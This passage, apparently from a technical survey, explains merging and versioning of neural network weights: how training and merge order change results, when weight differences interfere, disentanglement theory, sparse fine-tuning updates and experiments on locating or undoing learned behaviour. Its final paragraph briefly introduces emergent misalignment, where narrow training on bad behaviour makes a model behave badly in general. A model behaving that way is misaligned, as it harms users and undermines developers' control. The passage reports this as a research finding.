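Fine-tuning takes many more steps. Sweeney used the formula to predict which of two training orders would give the lower loss on a third kind of text, and checked the predictions in 1,020 trials on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The training changed only a small subset of the weights. The predictions were right 93.0% of the time after one step on each kind of text, 81.5% after 20 steps and 65.3% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) used longer training on a model with 7 billion weights. There, a score based on the same idea ranked six pairs of tasks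 the wrong way round, giving higher scores to pairs with smaller order effects. In four of the six pairs, the better order changed when training increased from one pass over the data to three. Six pairs is a small sample, but the results of both papers indicate that the prediction gets worse as training continues.

The effect of order also depends on the optimizer. The derivation assumes that each step depends only on the current gradient. AdamW, which many developers use for fine-tuning, keeps running averages of past gradients, so an early example keeps affecting later steps, while the last example affects only one. With AdamW, Sweeney's predictions were right only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps. A second Sweeney paper, *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), shows that this kind of memory generally makes the effect of order proportional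 to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. Halving the step size then only halves the effect, whereas with simple gradient descent it would cut the effect to a quarter.

The order of the training data can be enough to reverse a comparison between two models. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random orders for each. At the highest of three learning rates, 43.7% of comparisons between one run of each mixture picked a different winner than the average across runs. The average gap between the mixtures was only about 0.001 in loss, so this warning applies to close comparisons.

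Order effects can be very large when the second task overwrites the first. Kwapong trained small networks on pairs of simple image tasks in both orders. On handwritten digits, when both tasks used the same two outputs, training on the second task cut accuracy on the first by 35.0 percentage points on average and by 85.2 in the worst case. When each task had its own outputs, the average drop was 1.3 points. The first task's loss rose by almost exactly the difference in that loss between the two orders, so the order effect in these experiments was essentially the forgetting of the earlier task. Kwapong notes that the two amounts nearly match by construction, since a task trained last ends up close to its best result.

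### What order costs in practice

Order also affects merges of finished models if the operator isn't associative. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to use measures of how similar the models are to choose the merge operator and the order. In one experiment they merged three language models with 7 billion weights each, one an expert on the task being scored and two specialised in something else. They kept the chosen sequence of operators and shuffled only the order of the models.

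The measure is the share of the gap between the two other models' average score and the expert's score that merging closes. If the two other models average 40 points on a coding test, the expert scores 60 and the merged model scores 50, merging has closed half of the gap. Compared with a random order, the chosen order closed 47 percentage points more of the gap on code, 21 on answering with retrieved documents, 16 on mathematics and 11 on multilingual tasks.

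Part of these large effects may come from unequal shares. Bolton and colleagues merged two models at a time with equal weights, so under plain averaging the last model counts for half and the first two for a quarter each. Putting the coding expert last therefore tends to help on a coding test, and the network selected the order based on the task being scored. A team that wants all three abilities can give only one expert the larger share this way.

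*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) compares merging all tasks together with merging them one at a time. Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, and a task's weight difference responds more strongly to some patterns, or directions, in that list than to others. The joint method finds the strongest directions for each of eight image-classification tasks, removes from each task's weight difference whatever responds to the other seven tasks' strongest directions, and adds up what is left. Task order has no effect because the method filters each task against all the others. A sequential version filters each task only against the tasks before it.

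With eight directions per task, the joint version averaged 88.03% accuracy and the sequential version 69.64%. The loss fell on the tasks that came late:

| Task | Position | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | early | 99.59% | 99.07% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | early | 93.81% | 98.44% |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | late | 64.78% | 93.22% |
| Cars | late | 51.14% | 84.25% |
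| SUN397 (scenes) | late | 36.14% | 74.97% |

The joint figures for single tasks come from Xia's main experiment, which used 16 directions and averaged 89.45%. Some of the late tasks are harder, but the joint scores show that difficulty explains only part of the decline. The sequential version kept slightly more of the weight differences overall than the joint version, so the decline did not come from deleting too much. Xia attributes it to the fact that nothing filters the early tasks against the later ones. Any part of the early tasks' weight differences that lies along the later tasks' directions is added to the sum and disturbs those tasks.

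The joint method does not depend on merging order, but it is still unreliable. On eight language tasks with RoBERTa-large, an older language model, it scored 31.43, compared with 59.70 for task arithmetic. Part of that gap comes from scaling, because task arithmetic multiplied its differences by 0.2 while the joint method added them at full strength.

In other methods, the contributions of earlier tasks fade. *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging* (Shin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when an operator merges each new model into the previous result. The operator treats all the earlier tasks as a single item, so it can no longer give each of them a fair share, and each merge further distorts their weight changes. The paper's method stores a compact record alongside the merged model. Before the next merge, it uses the record to reverse the last round's distortion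 and separate the earlier tasks again, so the original models don't have to be kept.

In two other studies, order had little effect. *Benchmarking Data-Free Continual Model Merging for Whole-Slide Image Survival Analysis* (2026) tested several merging operators on models that predict patients' survival from tissue slides. Scores differed by less than 0.01 across three task orders, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *BACAM* (2026) merged agent models for tasks such as web shopping and found a standard deviation across orders of at most about 1.96 percentage points on any one task.

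Published order effects therefore range from zero to dozens of points. The algebra shows which operators cannot have an order effect. For other operators, a team has to measure the effect on its own models, and a result from one merge order is weak evidence about the others.

### Recomputing the merge from all contributions

A team can make its merges reproducible with an existing operator by keeping every contributed model and recomputing the merge from all of them whenever the collection changes. Gillespie builds this in two layers. The first layer manages only the set of contributions, each identified by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. When two participants exchange sets, each takes the union, and set union is commutative, associative and idempotent. The second layer sorts the contributions by hash, derives any random numbers from the hashes, and runs an ordinary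 merge operator on the sorted list.

Two participants with the same set therefore run the same calculation. All 26 operators passed Gillespie's tests in this arrangement. In another test, 100 simulated participants exchanged contributions in 20 random orders using SLERP, and they all ended with identical weights each time.

The drawback is that participants must store every contribution and repeat the full merge after each change. They also need identical hardware and software for the results to match exactly, and Gillespie tested only one type of processor. If one participant removes a contribution while another is adding it again, the contribution stays in, so a model withdrawn as harmful could come back.

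Reproducibility doesn't make the merged model better. Gillespie didn't test the merged model's behaviour, because the arrangement leaves the operator unchanged. For an operator that takes only two models at a time, hash order also determines how much each contribution counts. When SLERP merges three models in sequence, the last in hash order gets half of the weight and the others get a quarter each. Hash order is unrelated to quality, so it is effectively random, and random order did worse than a chosen one in Bolton and colleagues' experiment. Retraining a contribution, even slightly, changes its hash and can move it within the order. Operators that combine all the models in one step avoid this dependence on order.

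Sorting the contributions also cannot remove order effects that arose during training. If one group fine-tuned a model that already included another group's change, the resulting weight difference depends on that change and may not have the intended effect in a merge that leaves the change out.

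## Theory of when two weight changes interfere

Adding weight differences in any order gives the same weights, but the merged model may still lose something that one of the changes was meant to achieve. Checking whether two changes alter the same weights, the obvious counterpart of Git's line-by-line conflict check, can miss this interference and can also report interference where there is none, as two small examples show.

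### Why a weight is not like a line of code

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and two weights:

$$f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x).$$

Both weights start at 1, so the input $x = 1$ gives the output 1. One group raises $w_1$ to 2, and the output becomes 2. Another group keeps $w_1$ at 1 and raises $w_2$ to 2, which also gives 2. The merged network returns 2 × 2 = 4, while adding the two effects would give 3, even though the groups changed different weights.

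For increases of $a$ and $b$, the output is $(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$. The interaction term $ab$ arises because one weight multiplies the other's output. It is small when the changes are small. For example, two increases of 0.1 give 1.21, while adding their separate effects would give 1.20. In a deep network, each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it, so weights in different layers can interact this way almost anywhere in the network.

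The reverse case can occur in a linear model with just two weights, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Group A's change is (1, 1) and group B's is (1, −1). Both groups change both weights, and move the second in opposite directions. Group A tests its work on the input (1, 1), and group B on (1, −1).

| Change | Effect on A's input | Effect on B's input |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1) | +2 | 0 |
| B: (1, −1) | 0 | +2 |
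| Both: (2, 0) | +2 | +2 |

Each group gets exactly the effect it wanted. If a merge operator treats the opposite signs as a conflict, discards one of the two opposing entries and averages what is left, as TIES-Merging does, the merged change becomes either (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the other group's effect is lost.

Overlap in the weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for interference. In the linear model, what matters is how each change acts on the other group's inputs. An approximate version of this holds for any network. The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ lists how strongly the output for input $x$ responds to each weight of the base $\theta_0$, and for a small weight difference $\tau$,

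$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \tau \cdot \nabla f(x;\theta_0).$$

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show that as long as this approximation holds, change B leaves task A undisturbed exactly when

$$\tau_B \cdot \nabla f(x;\theta_0) = 0 \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of task A}.$$

The condition compares one change with the other task's gradients rather than with the other change, although comparing the two changes would be much easier. In the linear example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles and happen not to interfere. If group A's input were (1, 0) instead, the two changes would still be at right angles, but change B would add 1 to group A's output.

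### Reordering hidden units

The size of a weight difference can also be a misleading measure of how much the function changed. Swapping the two units of the earlier network relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*) leaves its function unchanged, but the weight difference is (−2, 2), which is larger than either set of weights.

The general rule is short. Suppose a layer computes $\sigma(Wz + b)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by $V$. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units. Replacing $W$, $b$ and $V$ by

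$$W' = PW, \qquad b' = Pb, \qquad V' = VP^{\top}$$

leaves the network's output unchanged, because $P^{\top}$ puts the units back in their old order before $V$ uses them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10<sup>3498</sup> such reorderings for a simple network with three layers of 512 units, and 10<sup>55109</sup> for ResNet50, a common image classifier.

Ainsworth and colleagues wanted to merge networks that had been trained separately from different random starts. They judged success by the loss barrier: the most by which the loss on the straight line between two models exceeds the average loss of the two. To lower it, they reordered the units of one model to match the other, in three ways:

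- They matched units that respond similarly to the same data.
- They matched units with similar weights, which requires no data. Finding the best match is NP-hard, so their algorithm improves one layer at a time, and it usually finishes within seconds or minutes.
- They learned the reordering by training, with the loss of the averaged model as the target. This worked best and cost by far the most.

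The barrier vanished for networks trained on handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it fell by 67%. A barrier remained between narrow networks. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect, so the method relies on some regularity in the solutions that ordinary training produces.

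In one test resembling collaborative development, they trained two models on different parts of a 100-class dataset, each part dominated by a different half of the classes. Aligning and averaging the two models produced a model with a lower test loss than either original, though not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than a model trained on all the data. Alignment removes differences that don't affect the function, but the remaining differences can still interfere.

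Models fine-tuned from one base mostly don't need alignment. The thesis *Model Merging* traces this to experiments by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, who copied a partly trained network, trained the copies on the same data in different random orders, and measured the barrier between them. If the network was copied after an early stage of training, the copies stayed connected. The thesis concludes that the main difficulty for models with a shared base is interference between tasks. Ainsworth and colleagues cite an exception, a study that found barriers even between fine-tuned models.

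Alignment also matters when the base model is replaced. Git's rebase command replays a programmer's changes on top of a newer version of a project. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) tried the equivalent for weights in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*. Adding the old weight difference to the new base may not work if the new base comes from a different starting point or different data. Their method finds a reordering that matches the old base to the new one and applies the same reordering to the weight difference.

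Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, make this harder because their attention layers consist of parallel parts called heads, and mixing units from different heads changes the network's function. Rinaldi and colleagues therefore match whole heads first and then the units inside each pair of heads. The transferred differences improved the new base on the fine-tuned task without any training or data. Reordering is only part of the problem, because a transformer's weights can also be changed continuously without changing its function, according to a 2025 conference tutorial also called *Model Merging*.

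### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the condition under which weight differences act independently. Each task $t$ has a weight difference $\tau_t$ and a set of inputs $D_t$, and no input belongs to two tasks. The model is weight disentangled if, over a chosen range of coefficients $\alpha_t$,

$$
f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=
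\begin{cases}
f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t,\\
f(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task.}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose a team merges a medical and a legal fine-tune. Disentanglement requires the merged model to answer medical questions as the medical model would alone, and to answer a question about a recipe as the base model would. Setting the medical coefficient to zero would then restore the base model's answers to medical questions and leave the legal answers unchanged, so a revert would work in behaviour as well as in arithmetic. Disentanglement does not improve the answers, so if the medical model was poor, the merged model will be equally poor on medicine.

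Disentanglement resembles semantic conflict-freedom, which Sousa and colleagues' tool SafeMerge checks for programs. A conflict-free merge keeps every output that a branch changed and every output that neither branch changed. SafeMerge compares the programs' outputs to find what each branch changed, and treats every change as intended. Disentanglement instead assigns inputs to tasks in advance and forbids any effect outside them. If medical fine-tuning also alters the model's recipes, a merge that keeps the altered recipes could satisfy conflict-freedom but would violate disentanglement.

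They also differ where both changes affect the same input. In the two-weight network above, each group changed the output from 1 to 2. Under the program definition, the merge would therefore have to return 2, and both 3 and 4 would count as conflicts. Disentanglement doesn't cover this case because it assumes that tasks share no inputs, but many contributions to a language model affect the same inputs. For example, a change that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and a change that makes it better at programming both apply to a request for malicious code.

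Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how closely CLIP, the image model used in the order experiments above, meets the definition. For pairs of tasks, they counted how often the merged model and the single-task model chose different classes. Disagreement was low for small coefficients and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the $ab$ term, which makes interactions grow faster than the changes that cause them.

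They then removed the interactions by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network instead of the network itself. In that approximation, the effects of two weight differences add exactly. The table gives average accuracies in per cent for the smallest CLIP model over eight tasks. In the subtraction test, they subtracted one task's difference from the base and chose a coefficient that kept accuracy on ImageNet, the control, near its original level.

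| Model | All eight differences added | Target task after subtraction | Control task after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unchanged | 48.4 | 48.4 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 24.0 | 60.7 |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 76.5 | 10.9 | 60.8 |

Linearization helped both operations, but the merged model still reached only 85.4% of the accuracy of the separate linearized models. Even when the effects of two weight changes add up exactly, each change can alter outputs on inputs it was not meant to affect. The linear approximation is also inaccurate for ordinary fine-tuning. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied ordinary weight differences to the linearized network, accuracy after addition dropped from 71.4% to 57.1%. The gradient condition from Liu and colleagues is therefore only a rough guide to ordinarily fine-tuned models.

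Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. Starting from random weights, the same architecture reached 48.5% on average when fine-tuned on single tasks, but adding the weight differences together gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. Liu and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model is disentangled because it uses different internal features for different tasks, such as recognising cars and reading digits. They prove that, when the linear approximation holds, the weight differences for two tasks don't interfere if the tasks share no features. They add that this condition is rarely met in practice and that nobody can enforce it directly.

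As indirect evidence for separate features, they report that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly orthogonal. This is weak evidence, because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal too.

### Weight differences as gradients

A weight difference is the sum of the steps that training took, and each step follows a gradient. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, use this to compare merging with training on all tasks together. If fine-tuning consists of a single gradient step computed on a task's entire dataset, the weight difference is

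$$\tau_t = -\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_0),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss on task $t$. The sum of several such differences is exactly one step on the sum of the losses, so merging and joint training produce the same model. After more steps they differ by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$ that depends on the curvature of the losses, plus smaller terms.

The single-weight model from the training-order calculation shows how the gap arises. Its losses are $\theta^2/2$ for task A and $(\theta-1)^2/2$ for task B. The weight starts at $\theta = 0$, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$.

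| Steps | A alone | B alone | Sum of differences | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Many | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Joint training settles halfway between the two tasks' best values. Adding the weight differences after separate training gives B's best value, because the weight started at A's best value and A's difference is therefore zero. The sum doesn't show that task A needed the weight to stay where it was. Halving the coefficients would fix this example, but a team would have to know that halving was needed.

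Two weight changes can interfere even when merging them gives exactly the same result as joint training. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two losses and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one gradient step on task B changes the loss on task A by about $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$. When the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the step increases the loss on A, and merging doesn't remove this conflict.

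Zhou and colleagues found that early training matters most in practice. On seven image benchmarks, merging models after one pass through the data worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The gradients of the first five passes also pointed in similar directions. Their exact result does not carry over to the way deployed models are usually trained, where one pass consists of many small steps and the optimizer is usually a variant of Adam.

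### When addition and subtraction provably work

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove conditions under which task vectors work in a network that is not linearized. They study a transformer with one layer and one attention head that answers yes-or-no questions. Each task has a single pattern $\mu$, and the label depends only on whether $\mu$ or its opposite $-\mu$ appears more often in the input.

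The relation between two tasks is then a single number, $\alpha = \mu_1 \cdot \mu_2$, which lies between −1 and 1. It is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated ones and negative for contradictory ones. The merged model is $\theta_0 + \tau_1 + \lambda\tau_2$. If fine-tuning ran long enough on large enough batches, and $\lambda$ is not too large, the theorems give these results:

- Both tasks succeed if $\alpha \ge 0$ and $\lambda \ge 1 - \alpha + \beta$, where $\beta$ is a small constant. For contradictory tasks, Li and colleagues conclude that no $\lambda$ works.
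- The model performs task 1 and fails at task 2 if the tasks are unrelated and $\lambda \le 0$, or if they are contradictory and $\lambda$ is negative within a certain range. For aligned tasks this is possible only when the alignment is weak.

Li and colleagues checked the pattern on a real image transformer that had to tell odd from even digits. The digits were red or green, and colour went with parity in the same way in both tasks (aligned), in opposite ways (contradictory) or in only one of them (unrelated). They searched for the best $\lambda$ for each goal:

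| Tasks | Goal | Best λ | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Learn both | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Unrelated | Forget task 2 | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | Learn both | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Aligned | Forget task 2 | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | Learn both | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Contradictory | Forget task 2 | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the same weights as adding $\tau_2$ and later reverting it. For the aligned tasks, that exact revert leaves 90.5% accuracy on task 2, because the first change gave the model much the same skill. The model in the last row scores 5.0%, where guessing would score 50%, so it is giving the wrong answer almost every time, apparently by following task 1's colour rule. Its low score does not mean that it has lost the information needed for task 2.

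These experiments extend the tests in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), where Ilharco and colleagues introduced the method. Li and colleagues point out that those tests covered tasks whose weight differences were almost at right angles. The theorems describe a much simpler setting than any deployed model. They assume random starting weights, from which addition failed in Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments. The proofs work because each task depends on one clean pattern, which real data do not guarantee.

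Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, make fewer assumptions about the network and get a weaker result. They assume that every fine-tuning run reached a point where its loss has zero gradient, that no weight difference has a squared length above $C$, and that the coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1. Then, for each task $i$,

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_{\text{merged}}) - \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) \le L_i\,C\,(1+\epsilon),$$

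where $\theta_i$ is the model fine-tuned on that task, $L_i$ limits the curvature of its loss nearby, and $\epsilon$ measures the largest overlap between any two weight differences. The bound limits the damage but doesn't show that merging helps. Zeng and colleagues note that the untouched base satisfies the same inequality without the $\epsilon$ term, so the guarantee for the merged model is no better than the guarantee for doing nothing. Their theorem on subtraction limits the harm to other tasks and leaves open whether the model forgets the target.

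### Checking the conditions on a large model

The conditions above cover every input of a task, but nobody can list every medical question people might ask a language model. Without a counterpart to SafeMerge's proofs, researchers have to test a sample of inputs. Computing $\tau_B \cdot \nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ for one input is feasible but gives only an approximate answer, while running the merged model on that input gives the exact answer.

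Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025), in *DivMerge*, provide a way to measure disentanglement in language models. They compare the merged model's probabilities for possible answers with those of each fine-tuned model on that model's own task, and choose the merging coefficients that minimize the total discrepancy. They prove that this total can reach zero only if the merge is disentangled on those tasks. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it needs example inputs for every task, which someone who downloads a stranger's weights may not have. The total also leaves out inputs outside these tasks, so it can't detect side effects on them.

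The other quantities are no easier to obtain. Zeng and colleagues' bound requires a limit on curvature throughout a region of weight space, and a reliable limit for a network with billions of weights is likely to be too loose to use. Li and colleagues' $\alpha$ comes from patterns that the theory specifies in advance, but for their image experiment they had to estimate it by comparing the two fine-tuned models' outputs on test data.

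Testing every pair of contributions is not enough either, and a team still has to test the full merge. In the linear approximation, effects add up, so if no pair of changes interferes, the whole set doesn't. Real networks lack this property. For example, suppose a unit computes relu($w_1 + w_2 + w_3 - 2$) with all three weights at 0, and three groups each raise a different weight to 1. The output stays at 0 after any one or two of these changes, but all three together raise it to 1.

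## Experiments on where a learned behaviour sits in the weights

A programmer could easily find the commit that raised the shipping charge because it was local in three ways. It altered one line out of five, that line set the charge, and the tax calculation worked as before. In a neural network, the equivalent properties are that training alters few weights, that the altered weights carry the new behaviour, and that the effect stays on the inputs it was meant for. A change to a network can have one of these properties without the others. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in separate experiments.

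### How many weights change

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning left 6–15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% unchanged.

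Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training changes fewer of a model's weights when the model already assigns the training text a high probability. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers that the model itself had written left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and they count it as reinforcement learning. It left only about 7% of the weights unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. Reinforcement learning itself therefore doesn't seem to be the reason so few weights change.

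The figures also depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For the model with the fewest changes, tightening that tolerance to 0.00000001 raises the share of values counted as changed from 4% to 28%.

Rounding matters even more, because BF16, the 16-bit number format that most of these models use, keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078, so a weight of 1 that training raises to 1.003 rounds back to 1. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the general rule that a weight $w$ has to move by about $|w|/256$ before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02 that is about 0.00008, and a single step of reinforcement learning is usually far smaller. The training program keeps a second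 copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, FP32, where small steps can add up until they are large enough to change the BF16 value.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the effect of the format on a model with 30 billion weights. During one reinforcement-learning run, these shares of the weights changed at a typical update:

| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
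| FP32 (32 bits) | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer steps than BF16) | 2.43% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

These shares are for single updates, so they are not comparable with Mukherjee and colleagues' figures for whole training runs. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights over whole runs, partly on newer models, with a test suited to BF16. They found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They add that rounding can't be the whole explanation, since the FP32 copy accumulates small steps, so reinforcement learning must also push some weights much less than others.

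The BF16 count is still the right one for storing or sending a diff. Hu and colleagues transmitted only the changed values and their positions, which cut the data up to about a hundredfold. The receiving copy of the model matched the original bit for bit, so small, exact diffs are possible for some kinds of training. But training may still have changed a weight that is missing from such a diff, whereas a line missing from a Git diff did not change.

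### Sparse changes are spread across the network

Even when the diff is small, the changed weights are spread across the model rather than grouped together, for example in one layer. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar shares of changed weights in nearly every weight matrix, except in the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. Hu and colleagues found at least one changed value in more than 94% of their model's weight tables at each update. Their model is a mixture of experts, which has many separate blocks but uses only a few of them to process any given word. Even so, 98% of the tables in those blocks changed in every one of ten consecutive updates.

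The changes are also close to full rank, at 99.2–99.8% of the maximum in the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. Sparse and low-rank are different properties. In a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, changing only the diagonal alters 0.02% of the entries, but the change has full rank because it affects every row and column independently. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 can change all 16.8 million entries, but only in combinations of eight patterns. Both kinds of change can be stored compactly even if they are spread across the table.

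Which weights change in training depends heavily on the base model, so their positions give little information about what the model learned. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from the same base with different data and methods. In the layer they examined, on average 55–60% of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with the 37–47% expected by chance. People who train the same base for unrelated purposes will therefore change many of the same weights, which affects how well sparse updates merge.

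### Where a fact is stored and where it can be edited

Knowing which weights changed doesn't show which ones the behaviour depends on. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The new models had nearly the same weights as the originals and scored as well or better. So the other weights didn't have to change, but this doesn't show that all the changed weights were needed. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) describes tests in which researchers discarded part of the updates from supervised fine-tuning. Discarding updates to the weights that reinforcement learning had changed most had about the same effect on accuracy as discarding updates at random.

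An older line of research tried to find where a language model stores a single fact and to edit it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this works, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activity. GPT-J gives the answer "Seattle" a probability of 92%.
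2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy the recorded activity back in at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one layer, to replace the fact with a false one, and repeated this at different layers. If facts had to be edited where they are stored, the edits should have worked best at the layers that tracing identified. At the layer ROME normally uses, the correlation between the tracing results and the edit's success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Across several editing methods and goals, including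 erasing a fact and strengthening it, adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information stored in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In the shop's code, a programmer could similarly leave `shipping = 8` in place and add `shipping = 5` below it, and the customer would pay the right amount. The experiment covers short factual statements in small models from before 2023, and better ways of locating information may better predict how well an edit works. Still, it shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that the editor found where the fact was stored.

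### Undoing part of a change and keeping only that part

Version control deals with changes made after the base, so a more direct test is to undo parts of a model's fine-tuning. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) did this with CLIP, the image model from the merging experiments. They fine-tuned its last six blocks on image-classification tasks and then intervened on one group of weights at a time. Reversion resets the group to its base values and leaves the rest of the fine-tuning in place, while retention keeps the group's fine-tuning and resets everything else.

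Write $A$ for accuracy, $C$ for the group, and $\theta_{-C}$ and $\theta_{C}$ for the models after reversion and retention. The two measures are

$$\text{cost of undoing } C = A(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) - A(\theta_{-C}), \qquad \text{recovery from } C = \frac{A(\theta_{C}) - A(\theta_{\text{base}})}{A(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) - A(\theta_{\text{base}})}.$$

One task was to recognise patterns in financial charts. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Undoing the changes to the value and output weights of the attention layers, which determine what information attention passes on, left accuracy at 98.5%. By that test the changes did nothing. Yet a model with only those changes scored 82.2%, which is 0.81 of the whole improvement. The other large group in each block is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position of the image separately. The results for both groups were:

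| Task | Cost of undoing attention changes (points) | Recovery from attention changes alone | Cost of undoing MLP changes (points) | Recovery from MLP changes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.0 | 0.81 | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images | 1.0 | 0.87 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Flowers | 1.5 | 0.55 | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 3.0 | 0.44 | 12.4 | 0.81 |
| Aircraft | 6.1 | 0.43 | 12.7 | 0.68 |

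On every task, the two recoveries add up to more than 1, so the improvement can't be divided into separate shares for each group. For example, suppose a network recognises a chart if a score exceeds 0.5. The base model scores 0, and fine-tuning adds 1 through attention and another 1 through the MLP, so the tuned model scores 2. Undoing either change leaves a score of 1, which is still enough. Removing one change therefore appears to do no harm, while keeping only one preserves the full improvement. The old behaviour returns only when both are undone. Neither change can be singled out as responsible, because the model needs at least one of them and either is enough.

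The example also suggests that accuracy is too coarse a measure, since the score falls from 2 to 1 without any visible effect. Liao and colleagues found the same in CLIP. They measured the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. On the chart task, undoing the attention changes lowered the average margin from 7.6 to 6.1 while accuracy stayed the same. The margin fell on all the other tasks too. Smaller margins probably make it easier for the next change to cause errors.

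The location of the weight changes still matters. As a control, Liao and colleagues kept an equal number of randomly chosen weight changes in each layer. On the chart task, these recovered 56% of the improvement in loss, compared with 75% for the attention changes, and the attention changes did better than all ten random selections on every task. The 56% recovered by random selection shows that fine-tuning spreads its effect widely. Redundancy also varies between tasks, since undoing either group of changes noticeably worsened aircraft recognition. All the tasks used one family of image models and one training recipe, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

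Code can also be redundant, like the function with two calls to remove extra spaces, but a programmer can search for the second call. If someone undoes the changes to a suspect group of weights and the behaviour persists, they don't know how many other groups can produce it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A change is local in the remaining sense if it leaves the base model's answers unchanged on inputs outside its own task. Weight disentanglement, the condition from the theory of merging, requires this. The clearest violations are cases of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

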